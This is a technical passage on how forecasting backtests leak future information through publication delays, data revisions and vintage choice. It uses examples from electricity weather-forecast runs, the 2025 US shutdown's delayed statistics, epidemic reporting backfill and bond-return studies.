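| 07:00 | The morning run starts (06:00 UTC) |
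| 09:35 | Last chance to receive data for a trader who needs 15 minutes |
| 09:46 | Clients can see the morning run |
| 09:50 | The auction closes |
| 10:00 | The exchange has published the prices |
| 10:40 | The morning run is final |
| 10:50 | The deadline in code that reads 09:50 as UTC |

The issue rule picks the morning run, which started at 07:00. The publication rule also picks it if the action margin is zero, because the run was published four minutes before the deadline. In both cases the archive supplies the values as they stood at 10:40, which nobody had when the auction closed. With a margin of 15 minutes, the publication rule picks the overnight run, which is six hours older. The finalisation rule picks the overnight run whatever the margin. If the analyst gets the time zone wrong, however, the finalisation rule accepts the morning run, since 10:40 comes before 10:50. Alfalah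 found this failure on 94.6% of summer days.

Because data arrive in batches, changing the action margin matters only when it crosses a threshold. For most combinations of weather model, auction and season, any margin from zero to two hours selects the same run. The others have a single threshold, beyond which the trader loses a whole cycle (six hours for models that run four times a day, twelve for those that run twice). Under the finalisation rule, the threshold is 11 minutes for ICON in winter and 18 minutes for GFS in the winter afternoon auction. Rounding a margin from 10 minutes to 15 in the backtest can therefore change every forecast in a season or have no effect.

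### What the leaked forecasts were worth

Alfalah tested whether the wrong runs also looked more accurate by comparing forecasts with actual values on 882 delivery days between January 2024 and May 2026. The apparent gain is the percentage by which the average error was smaller for the issue rule's runs than for the finalisation rule's runs.

| Forecast of | Weather model | Auction | Gain, all days | Gain, summer |
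|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | GFS | Day-ahead | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Demand | ICON | Day-ahead | 13.5% | 24.2% |
| Wind | ECMWF | Day-ahead | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Wind | GFS | Day-ahead | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Wind | ICON | Day-ahead | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Solar | GFS | Day-ahead | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| Demand | GFS | Afternoon | −4.6% | −8.6% |

The range, from about −9% to +24%, is odd if leakage helps by supplying fresher weather. For wind, a run one day older is 25–35% less accurate. But demand forecasts lose only 1.5–3% in accuracy over a day, so weather that is six hours fresher should improve them by well under 1%, not 18%.

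Alfalah traced the demand result to the time of day each run starts. The 06:00 UTC run of GFS had an average demand error of 751 megawatts, and the errors grew through the noon and evening runs. The midnight run had the largest error, 920 megawatts, even though it was more recent than the evening run. At the day-ahead auction, the issue rule picked the best demand run of the day and the finalisation rule picked the worst. The reverse was true in the summer afternoon auction, which is why the leak made the forecasts look worse there. All three weather models show the same daily pattern, so it probably comes from the vendor's processing of demand, but Alfalah did not establish the cause.

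These are gains in the accuracy of the inputs. Alfalah did not use the inputs in a price model or a trading strategy, so the effect on backtested profit is still unknown. The numbers also come from only one vendor and one market. Other archives can have the same timing errors, but the size of the errors will differ.

Measured values of wind, solar and demand are published quickly, about 20 minutes after the half-hour they describe for solar and demand and 1.3 hours for wind, but are later revised. Alfalah downloaded the same history on 1 June and 7 October 2026. Wind values had changed on each of the 32 days before the first download, typically by 0.9%, and demand had changed by 0.2–0.3%. Solar had changed on 13 of those days, typically by 4.4%. Values more than 32 days old at the first download had not changed. The vendor overwrites old values, so this comparison misses any changes made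 before the first download, and the true revisions may be larger.

### When the release calendar breaks

Delays in economic statistics seem more dependable because agencies publish their release calendars in advance, so many backtests apply a fixed lag to each series. The software package macroforecast, for example, offers one lag for all series or a separate lag for each. Both options assume that a series' delay is constant.

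A US government shutdown suspended most federal statistical work from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The new release dates below come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* and from Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) notices, including *Economic Release Schedule Updates* (2025), BEA (2025) and BEA (2026).

| Figure | Planned date | New date |
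|---|---|---|
| September jobs report | 3 October | 20 November |
| September consumer prices | 15 October | 24 October |
| Third-quarter GDP, first estimate | 30 October | 23 December |
| September income and spending | 31 October | 5 December |
| October jobs report | 7 November | Cancelled; payroll figures on 16 December |
| October consumer prices | 13 November | Cancelled, apart from a few components |
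| October producer prices | 14 November | 14 January 2026 |
| October income and spending | 26 November | 22 January 2026 |
| November consumer prices | 10 December | 18 December |

Suppose a forecaster backtests a decision made on Monday 10 November 2025 and assumes that each month's jobs report comes out on the first Friday of the next month. The backtest would then use October's payroll figures, which came out five weeks after the decision. The latest report available that Monday was August's. A fixed lag would have to be about two months longer to be safe for every series in the table, and in ordinary years it would withhold data that was already available.

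October has no unemployment rate because nobody interviewed households that month. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Phantom Figures*, notes that the monthly rate had run without a break since 1948 and the consumer price index since 1921, so most forecasting code had never had to handle such a gap. Filling it with a straight line between September and November leaks future data. If the price index is 100 in September and 101 in November, the filled value for October is 100.5, and a model that forecasts November from October receives half of the change before BLS publishes it.

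Official agencies used the same kind of fill. BLS replaced the missing October value with an average of September and November when it seasonally adjusted the index, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. BEA used a similar average in its October spending report. Both averages were legitimate because the agencies published their results after November's prices were out. A backtest leaks November's prices if it treats the filled value as known in October.

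The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which publishes daily estimates of current inflation, avoided the problem. Its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025) explains that the bank filled in October 2025 with its model's own estimates as they stood on 17 December, the day before November's figures came out. The drawback is that October's value is estimated rather than measured. EconoTimes' *U.S. Shutdown Leaves Gaps in October 2026 Inflation Comparisons* (2026) reports that BLS would omit some 12-month inflation rates for October 2026, because calculating them requires October 2025 values that are missing.

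A backtest can handle all of this if it stores the actual release date of every observation and marks those that were never released, but not if it relies on a lag computed from a typical year.

### How delay shortens an early warning

Epidemiologists look for indicators that move before hospital admissions do, such as web searches or virus levels in wastewater. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, distinguish three kinds of lead. An association lead means that, in hindsight, the indicator's movements match later movements in admissions. A predictive lead means that the indicator improves forecasts on new data. An operational lead is a predictive lead that remains under real reporting delays, and it is the only kind a hospital can use.

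If an indicator leads admissions by two weeks but takes one week to reach the analyst, it gives one week of warning. More generally, suppose the indicator leads admissions by L days and arrives a days late, while the admissions data arrive b days late. On day t, the newest indicator value describes day t − a, so it can help predict admissions up to day t − a + L. That is L − a days after day t and L − a + b days after the newest admissions figure.

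An indicator can therefore be useful even when L − a is negative. With a lead of 5 days, a delay of 7 and admissions data that arrive 4 days late, it gives information about admissions two days ago, while the latest hospital count is for four days ago. A day's delay in the target offsets a day's delay in the indicator. Mellor and colleagues describe an example from Peccia and colleagues, in which wastewater led COVID-19 tests by more when the analysts dated tests by public report than by specimen collection.

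Recent counts are often late and incomplete, so an epidemic can seem to be falling only because reports are missing. Analysts can drop the incomplete days, which leaves less lead time, or estimate the missing reports, which adds uncertainty. When the original unrevised data no longer exist, they can at least imitate the delay. For example, Grover and colleagues removed the latest four days of wastewater data before each forecast, an approach Mellor and colleagues cite as good practice.

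### The cost of waiting too long

Lagging everything generously is the natural response to these traps, but forecasters reasonably object that it throws away information they will have. Bańbura and colleagues' survey of nowcasting, which means forecasting the present and the very recent past, found that estimates of GDP improve steadily as data arrive during the quarter, and concluded that forecasters should use new data as soon as they come out.

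The accuracy lost by lagging data longer than necessary depends heavily on the series. In Bańbura and Rünstler's test, getting the hard data one month sooner lowered the typical error by at most 0.02, so an unnecessary extra month of lag on those series would have done little harm. For British wind, a day-old forecast is a quarter to a third less accurate than a fresh one. Lagging measured electricity demand by 32 days to avoid revisions of 0.2–0.3% does not seem worthwhile, at least if the unseen early revisions are also small.

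Lags that are longer than necessary can also distort the choice between models. If every series gets the same long lag, those published quickly lose their advantage, just as they do in a backtest that ignores delays, so a team may drop a survey or weather feed that would have improved its forecasts. Long lags also cause training–serving skew if the live system uses the fresh values.

Recorded publication times remove most of the conflict, because the backtest can then use each value from the minute it became available. Without them, a forecaster can run the backtest with the shortest plausible delay and again with the longest. If the covariate helps in both, the exact delay hardly matters to the decision. If it helps only with the shortest, the forecaster should start recording arrival times before relying on it. The two backtests don't give strict bounds on performance, since an older demand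 forecast was sometimes better in Alfalah's data. Alfalah's eight-step protocol selects forecast runs by finalisation time and uses publication time as a check. This makes some values staler but ensures that the trader could have seen them.

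## Data vintages and revisions

A backtest can get every publication time right and still use numbers that nobody had at decision time. Statistical agencies keep revising figures after first publishing them, sometimes for decades, and an ordinary download contains only the newest version. In 2014, for example, BEA revised its estimate of US GDP for the start of 1947.

### Why agencies change published figures

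BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. Clements and Galvão (2019) note in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that about 25% of the components are extrapolated at that stage. The share falls to 23% in the second estimate, a month later, and to 13% in the third. Three rounds of annual revisions follow as fuller source data arrive.

In health data, most revisions come from late reports, which epidemiologists call backfill. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, found that Massachusetts had counted over 90% of a day's confirmed COVID-19 cases within a week. Insurance claims for COVID-19 in the Northeast took about two months to reach that level. Counts usually rise as reports come in. A share, such as the fraction of tests that are positive, can be revised up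 or down, because positive results and total tests are reported at different speeds.

Agencies also change what they measure. Every five years or so BEA makes a *benchmark revision*, which brings in large, infrequent surveys and new definitions. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) gives two examples. In early 1996 BEA changed how it weights the parts of GDP, which altered the whole history of the series. In July 2013 it began to count intellectual property products as output, which raised GDP for most past periods. Forecasters in 1994 were therefore trying to predict growth as it was measured then, not as it is measured in today's data.

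Some series change far more often than others. Agyekum and Obese counted the published versions of each US figure since 2000. On average, a monthly payroll figure has had 12.9 versions, quarterly GDP 10.3, consumer prices 5.0 and the unemployment rate 1.9. They call these revisions, but the counts evidently include the first release, because a Treasury yield spread that never changes has a count of 1.0. Many of the changes to unemployment come from yearly updates to seasonal adjustment.

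Revisions can be large relative to growth itself. Clements and Galvão cite a study of 18 countries in which the average revision to a quarter's growth, up or down, was 0.18 percentage points within five months and 0.40 within three years.

### A table of vintages

Economists track these changes in a table with reference dates down the side and vintages across the top. The table below gives US real GDP in billions of dollars, with the first release for each quarter in bold. The data come from a Philadelphia Fed archive that Clements and Galvão reproduce in part. Suppose a forecaster makes a decision using the 2014 Q2 vintage, and an analyst later backtests it using the 2015 Q1 vintage.

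| Reference quarter | 2013 Q4 | 2014 Q1 | 2014 Q2 (decision time) | 2014 Q3 | 2014 Q4 | 2015 Q1 (latest vintage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Q3 | **15,790.1** | 15,839.3 | 15,839.3 | 15,779.9 | 15,779.9 | 15,779.9 |
| 2013 Q4 | – | **15,965.6** | 15,942.3 | 15,916.2 | 15,916.2 | 15,916.2 |
| 2014 Q1 | – | – | **15,946.6** | 15,831.7 | 15,831.7 | 15,831.7 |
| 2014 Q2 | – | – | – | **15,985.7** | 16,010.4 | 16,010.4 |
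| 2014 Q3 | – | – | – | – | **16,150.6** | 16,205.6 |
| 2014 Q4 | – | – | – | – | – | **16,311.6** |

In the data available to the forecaster, the economy grew very slightly in the first quarter of 2014, from 15,942.3 to 15,946.6. In the latest vintage, it shrank by 0.5%, from 15,916.2 to 15,831.7. A backtest that uses the latest vintage therefore gives the model a contraction that was not in the forecaster's data.

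The information set at decision time contains the 2014 Q2 column and every column to its left. For most purposes the forecaster wants the newest value for each quarter, which is in the 2014 Q2 column. The older columns are still useful because they show how much BEA usually revises its first estimates.

A growth rate should be computed from two figures in the same data vintage. BEA's first figure for real GDP was 13,750.1 for 2013 Q1 and 15,648.7 for 2013 Q2. Between those two releases, the July 2013 benchmark revision changed both the definition of output and the base year for prices. Computing growth from the first releases gives 13.8% for the quarter, while the later vintage gives 0.4%.

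### Pseudo-real-time evaluation

Many researchers have only the latest vintage. For each past decision, they delete the rows after a cut-off date, fit the model to what remains, and forecast the next period. This is *pseudo-real-time evaluation*. In the table above, it means using the last column down to 2014 Q1.

The cut-off keeps later periods out of the fit. If the analyst also trims each series by its publication lag, the test reproduces the ragged edge. If the analyst cuts by reference date alone, publication delays leak too. Even a careful cut-off leaves four things uncontrolled:

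- The remaining rows contain revisions that agencies made after the decision.
- The model learns how the target relates to heavily revised figures, although in live use it will receive fresh ones.
- The series follows today's definitions, including concepts that did not exist at the time.
- The analyst chose the covariates and the type of model knowing how the period turned out.

Past vintages fix the first three problems but not the last. *Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (2020), a study of US activity in the pandemic recession, argues that an evaluator should not give past forecasters better data, models or judgment than they had. It concludes that only forecasts issued and permanently recorded at the time give a fully credible test. Confusingly, it uses "pseudo real time" for tests that do use past vintages, so readers have to check which data researchers used when they see the phrase.

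Revisions alone can account for an apparent gain in accuracy. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* re-examined a COVID-19 forecasting system whose hindsight forecasts had seemed 11% more accurate than the official ensemble, and found the two equally accurate where the latest data point later changed by 1% or less. An analyst with past vintages can measure this effect directly. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* proposes running the same model twice on the same dates and rows, once with the values visible at the time and once with the latest ones.

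### News and noise

How much a revision matters to a forecaster depends on how the agency produced its first figure. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) described two extremes.

If revisions are *noise*, the first release is the true value plus a measurement error, as when an agency publishes the raw result of a small sample. Later releases remove the error. An unusually high first release is then likely to be revised down, so the revision is partly predictable. First releases also vary more than final figures because they include the error.

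If revisions are *news*, the first release is an efficient forecast of the true value. The agency used all the information available when it published the release, so none of that information helps to predict the revision. Final figures then vary more than first releases, because they contain information that the first releases lacked.

The retailer's loss from revised data in the earlier example assumed noise, with the first estimate of national retail sales equal to the truth plus an error. Under news, the equations become

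X = S + N, Y = X + U,

where S is the first release, X the final figure and Y the retailer's sales, and where S, N and U are independent with variance 1.

1. The backtest reads X, and its expected squared error is 1.0, as before.
2. On Monday morning the planners have only S. The model fitted on X gives the covariate a weight of 1, so the forecast is S, the error is N + U, and the expected squared error is 2.0.
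3. A model fitted on S also gives it a weight of 1, because S is right about X on average. It makes the same forecast and has the same error, 2.0.

Training on X therefore does no further harm. The whole gap between 1.0 and 2.0 is information that the planners could not have had.

| Expected squared error | Noise: S = X + N | News: X = S + N |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest on X | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Live use, model fitted on X | 2.0 | 2.0 |
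| Live use, model fitted on S | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Live use, no covariate | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The first two rows are identical, so planners who see only a leaky backtest and the live results cannot tell which case they are in. Refitting on first releases cuts the error by a quarter under noise but gains nothing under news, where the covariate already reduces the error from 3.0 to 2.0. Planners who wrongly assumed noise and halved the covariate's weight would raise the error to 2.25.

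An analyst can test which case applies by regressing past revisions on the first releases and then on the final figures. A relationship with the first release is evidence against news, and a relationship with the final figure is evidence against noise. Mankiw and Shapiro ran such tests on US gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, from late 1975 to 1982. The revisions were almost unrelated to the earlier estimates but strongly related to the later ones, and neither interest rates nor stock returns predicted them. The growth rates also became more variable with each release. These results point to news, although Mankiw and Shapiro caution that the sample was small.

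News revisions can still be large. In the same data, when the first estimate was zero growth, there was an 80% chance that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate.

Clements and Galvão report a test of 25 US variables in which the revisions looked like news for nine, looked like noise for seven and fitted neither description cleanly for the other nine. Health counts that start low and climb follow a third pattern, since their revisions are highly predictable but do not average zero.

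### Which vintages to fit the model on

A forecaster who has past vintages still has to decide which to use for fitting. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, compared three strategies. Here y(t, s) is the target for period t as the agency reported it at time s, and x(t, s) is the same for the covariates. At time T, the forecaster has x(T, T) and wants to forecast the target for period T, for which the agency has not yet published any figure.

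| Strategy | Target values in the fit | Covariate values in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "as seen" | y(t, t) | x(t, t) |
| 2, "mixed" | y(t, T−1) | x(t, t) |
| 3, "conventional" | y(t, T−1) | x(t, T) |

The conventional strategy fits the model to the newest data, which is a single column of the GDP table. The as-seen strategy builds each training row from the column that was current at that row's date and never updates the row.

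Koenig and colleagues favor the as-seen strategy because it avoids the mismatch, described earlier, between a heavily revised history and fresh live inputs.

Their formal argument assumes that the first release of the target is efficient, so revisions to it are news. Let α be the true weight on x(t, t).

1. In the as-seen fit, the regression error is y(t, t) − αx(t, t), which is what the agency knew about the target at time t and the forecaster did not.
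2. The mixed fit adds the target's later revision to that error. The revision is unrelated to anything known at time t, so the estimate of α is still right on average, but it is less precise.
3. The conventional fit also adds revisions to the covariates. With one covariate, the estimated weight tends, as the sample grows, to

(αV + C) / (V + R),

where V is the variance of x(t, t), R is the variance of its revisions, and C is the covariance between the covariate's revisions and the target's revisions. This equals α only if C = αR. Otherwise the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that no amount of data will correct it.

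Suppose a covariate has no predictive value at decision time, so α is 0, but an agency revises it and the target in the same direction because both draw on the same late survey. With V and R equal to 1 and C equal to 0.5, the conventional fit gives the covariate a weight of 0.25. The forecaster keeps a covariate that adds only error, even though every number in the fit was public. The retailer's news example avoids this problem only because each revision to national sales corresponds to an equal change in the retailer's own sales, which has the same effect as C = αR.

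Koenig and colleagues recommend fitting to the first release of the target even when the aim is to forecast the final figure. If revisions are news, the model cannot predict them and they only add noise to the target, so leaving them out makes the estimated weights more precise. For one covariate, they calculate that this reduces expected squared error by 6.5% with 20 quarters of data and 0.7% with 200.

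One main objection is that the first release may not be efficient. In Koenig and colleagues' data, revisions to GDP growth showed no significant relationship with the monthly covariates (p = 0.448), but adding the first GDP release to the test lowered the p-value to 0.055, just above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting efficiency. The other is that definitions change, and old first releases follow old definitions. If a change is big enough to alter α, they suggest letting the model's coefficients shift at that date.

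A model that uses five months of history needs only a five-month snapshot from each past date, and back issues of government publications contain those. These snapshots are easier to collect than the full-length history for every vintage that a backtest of the conventional strategy needs. But *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* warns that if an archive started long after the series did, the earliest stored value may be a late revision, not a first release.

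### Results for US GDP

Koenig and colleagues tested the strategies by forecasting GDP growth in the current quarter from monthly changes in employment, industrial production and inflation-adjusted retail sales. They made 32 forecasts, one for each quarter from 1990 to 1997, and refitted the model each quarter to data from 1980 onward. They scored each forecast against growth as BEA reported it in January 1999. The table also includes the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts published about three weeks before BEA's first estimate.

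| Method | Root-mean-square error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As seen | 1.40 |
| As seen, with first releases only | 1.59 |
| Mixed | 1.62 |
| Conventional | 1.71 |
| January 1999 data throughout | 1.86 |
| Blue Chip consensus | 1.48 |
| GDP's own past growth only | 2.15 |

The as-seen fit had 18% lower error than the conventional fit, with the same model and the same live inputs. Most of the improvement came from fitting to first releases of GDP, which cut the squared error by 25% relative to the mixed fit, far more than the one-covariate calculation suggests. The GDP model has 16 coefficients, so precision matters more, but with only 32 forecasts some of the gain may be luck.

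The row for January 1999 data is a pseudo-real-time evaluation. It came fairly close to the live error of the conventional fit but greatly overstated the error of the as-seen fit. Someone who relied on it would have concluded that a simple model could not compete with professional forecasters, when the as-seen version matched them.

In later work, Clements and Galvão summarize studies in which the as-seen strategy tends to help most when the model has covariates beyond the target's own past, when the sample is short and when revisions are news. The strategy also gives better ranges around the forecast. When the target is the next first release, a conventional fit makes these ranges too wide if revisions are news and too narrow if they are noise.

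### Which version of the target to score against

The admissibility rule applies only to a forecast's inputs, so scoring a 2014 forecast against the 2026 vintage of the data is not leakage. The choice of vintage can still change the result.

Croushore lists six candidate vintages for US national accounts: the first release, the two monthly revisions, the first annual revision, the last figure before a benchmark revision and the latest vintage. He concludes that none is clearly best. He uses 53 years of professional forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP to show how much the choice matters. That share ranged from about 4% to 12%.

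| Version of the target | Average forecast error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Second monthly revision | 0.05 |
| First annual revision | 0.20 |
| Last before a benchmark revision | 0.20 |
| Latest vintage | 1.21 |

The forecasters look badly biased when judged against the latest vintage, but there is no significant evidence of bias against the second monthly revision. Most of the difference arises at benchmark revisions, when BEA changes definitions. The choice of vintage also affects whether the bias can be corrected. Croushore adjusted each forecast by the average error over the previous ten years, measured on the newest data available at the time. The adjustment raised the root-mean-square error by 33% against the second monthly revision but lowered it by 7% against the latest vintage.

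Sometimes the ranking of methods is more robust than the size of the errors. Koenig and colleagues scored their forecasts against three versions of GDP growth:

| Forecast | First estimate | Third estimate | January 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-seen fit | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| Blue Chip consensus | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Conventional fit | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.71 |

The order is the same in every column, but the errors are much smaller against early figures. Error rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version of the target.

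The decision a forecast serves is the best guide to which data vintage to score it against. A trader who bets on the market's reaction to a GDP release should score against the first release, because that is what moves prices. A hospital planner cares about how many patients arrived, including those recorded late. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) accordingly describes training on the data available at the time and scoring against later, corrected data. For economic series, the last figure before a benchmark revision has the advantage of following the definition the forecaster was using.

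Scoring against the latest vintage also treats forecasts unequally. A forecast for 2015 is scored against a figure with ten years of revisions, while one for last quarter is scored against a first release. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* avoids this by scoring against the value in force a fixed number of days after first publication (180 by default). If the archive does not yet reach that date, the forecast is not scored.

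By the same rule, a model may train on a figure's 180-day value only once the 180 days have passed. On 23 November 2026, for example, the planners could fit to 180-day values only for figures first published by 27 May. A backtest that also trains on the 180-day values of later figures leaks future revisions, even if every covariate has the right vintage.

### Forecasting the revision before using the data

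The as-seen strategy makes the training data resemble the live inputs. Forecasters can instead fit the model to final figures and correct the live input before using it. Clements and Galvão describe a version of this second approach by Kishor and Koenig, who wrote that the conventional approach "constructs a cider press and then feeds oranges into it", because it trains on revised data (the apples) and forecasts from unrevised data.

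The correction combines the first release with a prediction from the series' own history:

estimate = prediction + γ × (first release − prediction),

where γ is the variance of the prediction's error divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the release. If the model predicts growth of 2%, the agency first reports 4% and the two variances are equal, then γ is one half and the forecaster uses 3%. In the retail example with noise, the same logic replaces S with S/2, and the live error of the model fitted on X falls from 2.0 to 1.5, exactly what refitting on S achieves. With news, γ is 1 and there is nothing to correct.

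This limits what the method can do for series like GDP, whose revisions are mostly news. For US output growth and inflation, Clements and Galvão found that Kishor and Koenig's more elaborate model did no better than the as-seen fit. The method can do more with health data, because late reports follow regular patterns.

Tang and colleagues, from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects epidemic data, built a system called Delphi-RF to predict those revisions. It works in four steps:

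1. For each data source, they choose a target lag by which most reports have arrived. It is 14 days for confirmed cases in Massachusetts, 45 for antigen tests and 60 for insurance claims.
2. On each training date, they take past days that have already reached the target lag and pair the early reports with the value at that lag.
3. They fit a quantile regression, which predicts several points of a distribution instead of a single number. Its inputs include the average of the last seven days' reports, the day of the week and how much the figures for recent days have changed since their first release.
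4. They apply the fitted model to the newest reports, which gives a range of likely final values for each recent day.

A longer target lag captures more of the late reports but forces the model to learn from older reporting patterns, so Tang and colleagues cap it at 60 days.

The baseline for Delphi-RF was the average of the most recent reports as they stood. The errors below are approximate percentages for models trained on 180 days of data.

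| Data | Days since the reference date | Reports as they stood | Delphi-RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases, Massachusetts | 1 | 1,189% | 13% |
| COVID-19 insurance claims, count | 14 | About 20% | 13% |
| COVID-19 share of insurance claims | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| Share of antigen tests that were positive | 0 | 14% | 7% |

The first error is so large because the score measures ratios, and the eventual case count was typically about 13 times the count available after one day. The correction's advantage shrinks as reports come in, so it is most useful to forecasters who cannot drop the last few days of data.

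On the daily COVID-19 counts, Delphi-RF was about as accurate as Epinowcast and more accurate than NobBS, two established statistical packages for the same problem. It also trained faster, taking about 24 seconds on insurance claims in one state, compared with 40 minutes for Epinowcast and a minute and a half for NobBS. Speed matters in a backtest, which has to refit the revision model for many past dates using only the reports available on each.

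The system did worst when reporting habits changed suddenly. During the Omicron wave, from November 2021 to February 2022, its errors rose because it was still applying patterns from weeks earlier. A revision model can therefore fail during a surge, when hospitals most need the numbers. Tang and colleagues measured only how close the corrected figures came to the later ones, and did not test how much the corrections improve a forecast that uses the figures as covariates.

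## How much revised data flatters a covariate

When the same model is tested on revised data and on the figures available at the time, the difference in results varies widely between studies. In one study of bond returns, revised economic data seemed to cut squared forecast errors by 13%, but the figures investors had at the time cut them by only 2%. A later study of the same market found that revised data made economic covariates look less useful than the figures available at the time did.

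### Bond returns

An investor who buys a five-year US Treasury note and sells it a year later may earn more or less than the interest on a one-year note. The difference is the *excess return*. Economists had found that macroeconomic data predict excess returns even after allowing for the information in current interest rates. This was puzzling, because investors could have traded on the same data until the advantage disappeared. *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror* (Ghysels, Horan and Moench, 2012) pointed out that the earlier studies all used revised data, which investors did not have when they traded. The figures below come from the paper's 2014 revision.

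They collected 68 monthly series on production, jobs, housing, income, prices and money from the St. Louis Fed's archive, covering March 1982 to December 2007. They reduced these to one number per month, the first principal component, which is the weighted average that captures as much of the series' common movement as possible. They computed this factor once from the final figures and once from the figures available each month. The target was the same in both runs, as were the other inputs, two spreads between Treasury yields.

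The two factors could differ substantially because, for the median series, the variance of the revisions was 41% of the variance of the final figures. The table shows how much of the variation in one-year excess returns each model explained, with a small penalty for extra inputs.

| Inputs | Two-year notes | Five-year notes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield spreads only | 18% | 19% |
| Spreads and the factor from revised data | 26% | 24% |
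| Spreads and the factor from data available at the time | 21% | 21% |

More than half of the factor's apparent contribution disappeared for both maturities.

Ghysels and colleagues also forecast each month's return from January 1995 to December 2006 with models fitted only to earlier months. Adding the revised factor to the spreads cut the mean squared error by 13% for two-year notes and 11% for five-year notes. The real-time factor cut it by 2% for both, which was still statistically significant. Without the spreads, the real-time factor did slightly worse than a forecast equal to the average past return.

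### Which part of a revised value predicts returns

To find the source of the extra accuracy, Ghysels and colleagues split each final value into three parts. Suppose that at the end of March the newest published figure for output growth is 0.2%, for February. In April the agency reports 0.5% for March, and it later revises this to 0.1%.

| Part of March's final value | How to compute it | Example |
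|---|---|---|
| Real-time part | Newest figure available in March | 0.2 |
| Lag part | First release for March minus that figure | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Revision part | Final value minus first release | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Total | | 0.1 |

If investors had known the final value, its three parts (real-time, revision and lag) would have had equal weights in a regression, because only their total would have mattered. Ghysels and colleagues tested for equal weights and firmly rejected the hypothesis. The revision part had about twice the weight of the others, and it was the only part that significantly predicted returns on its own. In the forecasting test, it cut the squared error by 10% for two-year notes and 9% for five-year notes, although no investor could have used it.

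A revision can predict bond returns because bond prices respond to news. If growth in March turns out weaker than first reported, investors learn this over the following months. They may then expect lower interest rates, which raises bond prices. The final March figure includes that news, so it is related to bond returns over those months even if nothing known in March was.

As in the conventional fit described earlier, a regression on the final figure gives weight to a covariate that had no predictive value at decision time. A regression on the first release would correctly give it zero weight. But if macroeconomic data do have some predictive value, the first release tends to understate it, because investors usually know more about the economy than one release contains.

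News cannot explain everything, though, because revisions made more than a year after the first release, when the one-year return was already fixed, predicted returns about as well as those made within the first year. Ghysels and colleagues suspect seasonal adjustment. Agencies estimate seasonal patterns using data from before and after each month, and a recession can distort the estimate. A revised figure for March may therefore depend on how the economy did over the following year, which also affected bond returns.

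One objection is that good investors might have anticipated the revisions. To test this, Ghysels and colleagues predicted each final series from information available at the time. Real-time figures explained 5% of the variation in the median series. Adding past revisions and market prices raised this to 9%, and adding surveys of professional forecasters raised it to 12%. Without the surveys, only the part of the final data that they could not predict helped to forecast returns. With the surveys, the predictable part helped for two-year notes, though only at the 10% significance level, and did not help for five-year notes. They acknowledge that investors may have known things these inputs miss.

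Some predictive power survived the switch to real-time data. Adding the real-time factor and a survey factor to the spreads lowered squared error by 8% for two-year notes but raised it by 3% for five-year notes. Payroll employment kept more of its predictive power than the broad factor did. From 1990 to 2007, adding the final payroll figures to a model of two-year returns raised the share of variation it explained from 17% to 37%, while adding the first releases instead raised it to 29%. The journal version, *Forecasting through the Rearview Mirror* (Ghysels, Horan and Moench, 2018), again concluded that using real-time data substantially reduces the predictive power of macroeconomic variables.

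The sample is small for such a noisy target. The years 1982 to 2007 contain only about 25 non-overlapping one-year returns, and the forecasting test covers 12 years.

### A later study with a different result

Hoogteijling, Martens and van der Wel (2022), in *Forecasting Bond Risk Premia using Stationary Yield Factors*, ran a similar comparison with data from 1971 to 2018, bonds of two to ten years and 128 macroeconomic and financial series. They also changed the interest-rate inputs to summarize how yields had changed over the past year rather than the level of yields. The table shows how much each set of inputs reduced the squared error from 1990 onward, compared with forecasting the average past return.

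| Inputs | Two-year bonds | Five-year bonds | Ten-year bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in yields only | 17.7% | 18.8% | 14.4% |
| With revised macroeconomic data | 5.7% | 18.4% | 23.0% |
| With macroeconomic data available at the time | 12.7% | 19.7% | 26.0% |

Revised data gave worse forecasts than real-time data at all six maturities tested. A researcher with only revised data would have concluded that macroeconomic covariates add nothing to forecasts for five-year bonds, but the covariates gave a small gain with real-time data.

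Whether the macroeconomic covariates looked better or worse on revised data depended on the interest-rate inputs. When Hoogteijling and colleagues used the level of yields instead of changes, revised data looked better than real-time data at every maturity, although all of those models did worse than predicting the average past return.

Hoogteijling and colleagues attribute the difference from Ghysels and colleagues' earlier study to the kind of covariate used. The factor in that study mostly tracked output and employment, which agencies revise heavily. With changes in yields, the selection procedure more often picked factors built from interest rates and prices, much of which are final when first published. This explains why revisions would have a small effect, but not why revised data would do worse. The procedure reselects factors every month and can choose differently on different vintages,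 so part of the gap may be luck.

The test also understates the difference between real-time and revised data. Hoogteijling and colleagues had vintages only from August 1998 onward, so for earlier years their "real-time" run used revised data with a one-month delay.

Revised data also changed which type of model looked best. Hoogteijling and colleagues gave the macroeconomic data to both a neural network that used the level of interest rates and a linear regression that used changes in them. They measured the value of the forecasts as the yearly fee, as a percentage of wealth, that a hypothetical risk-averse investor would pay for them.

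| Model and macroeconomic data | Five-year bonds | Ten-year bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, revised | 1.17% | 1.38% |
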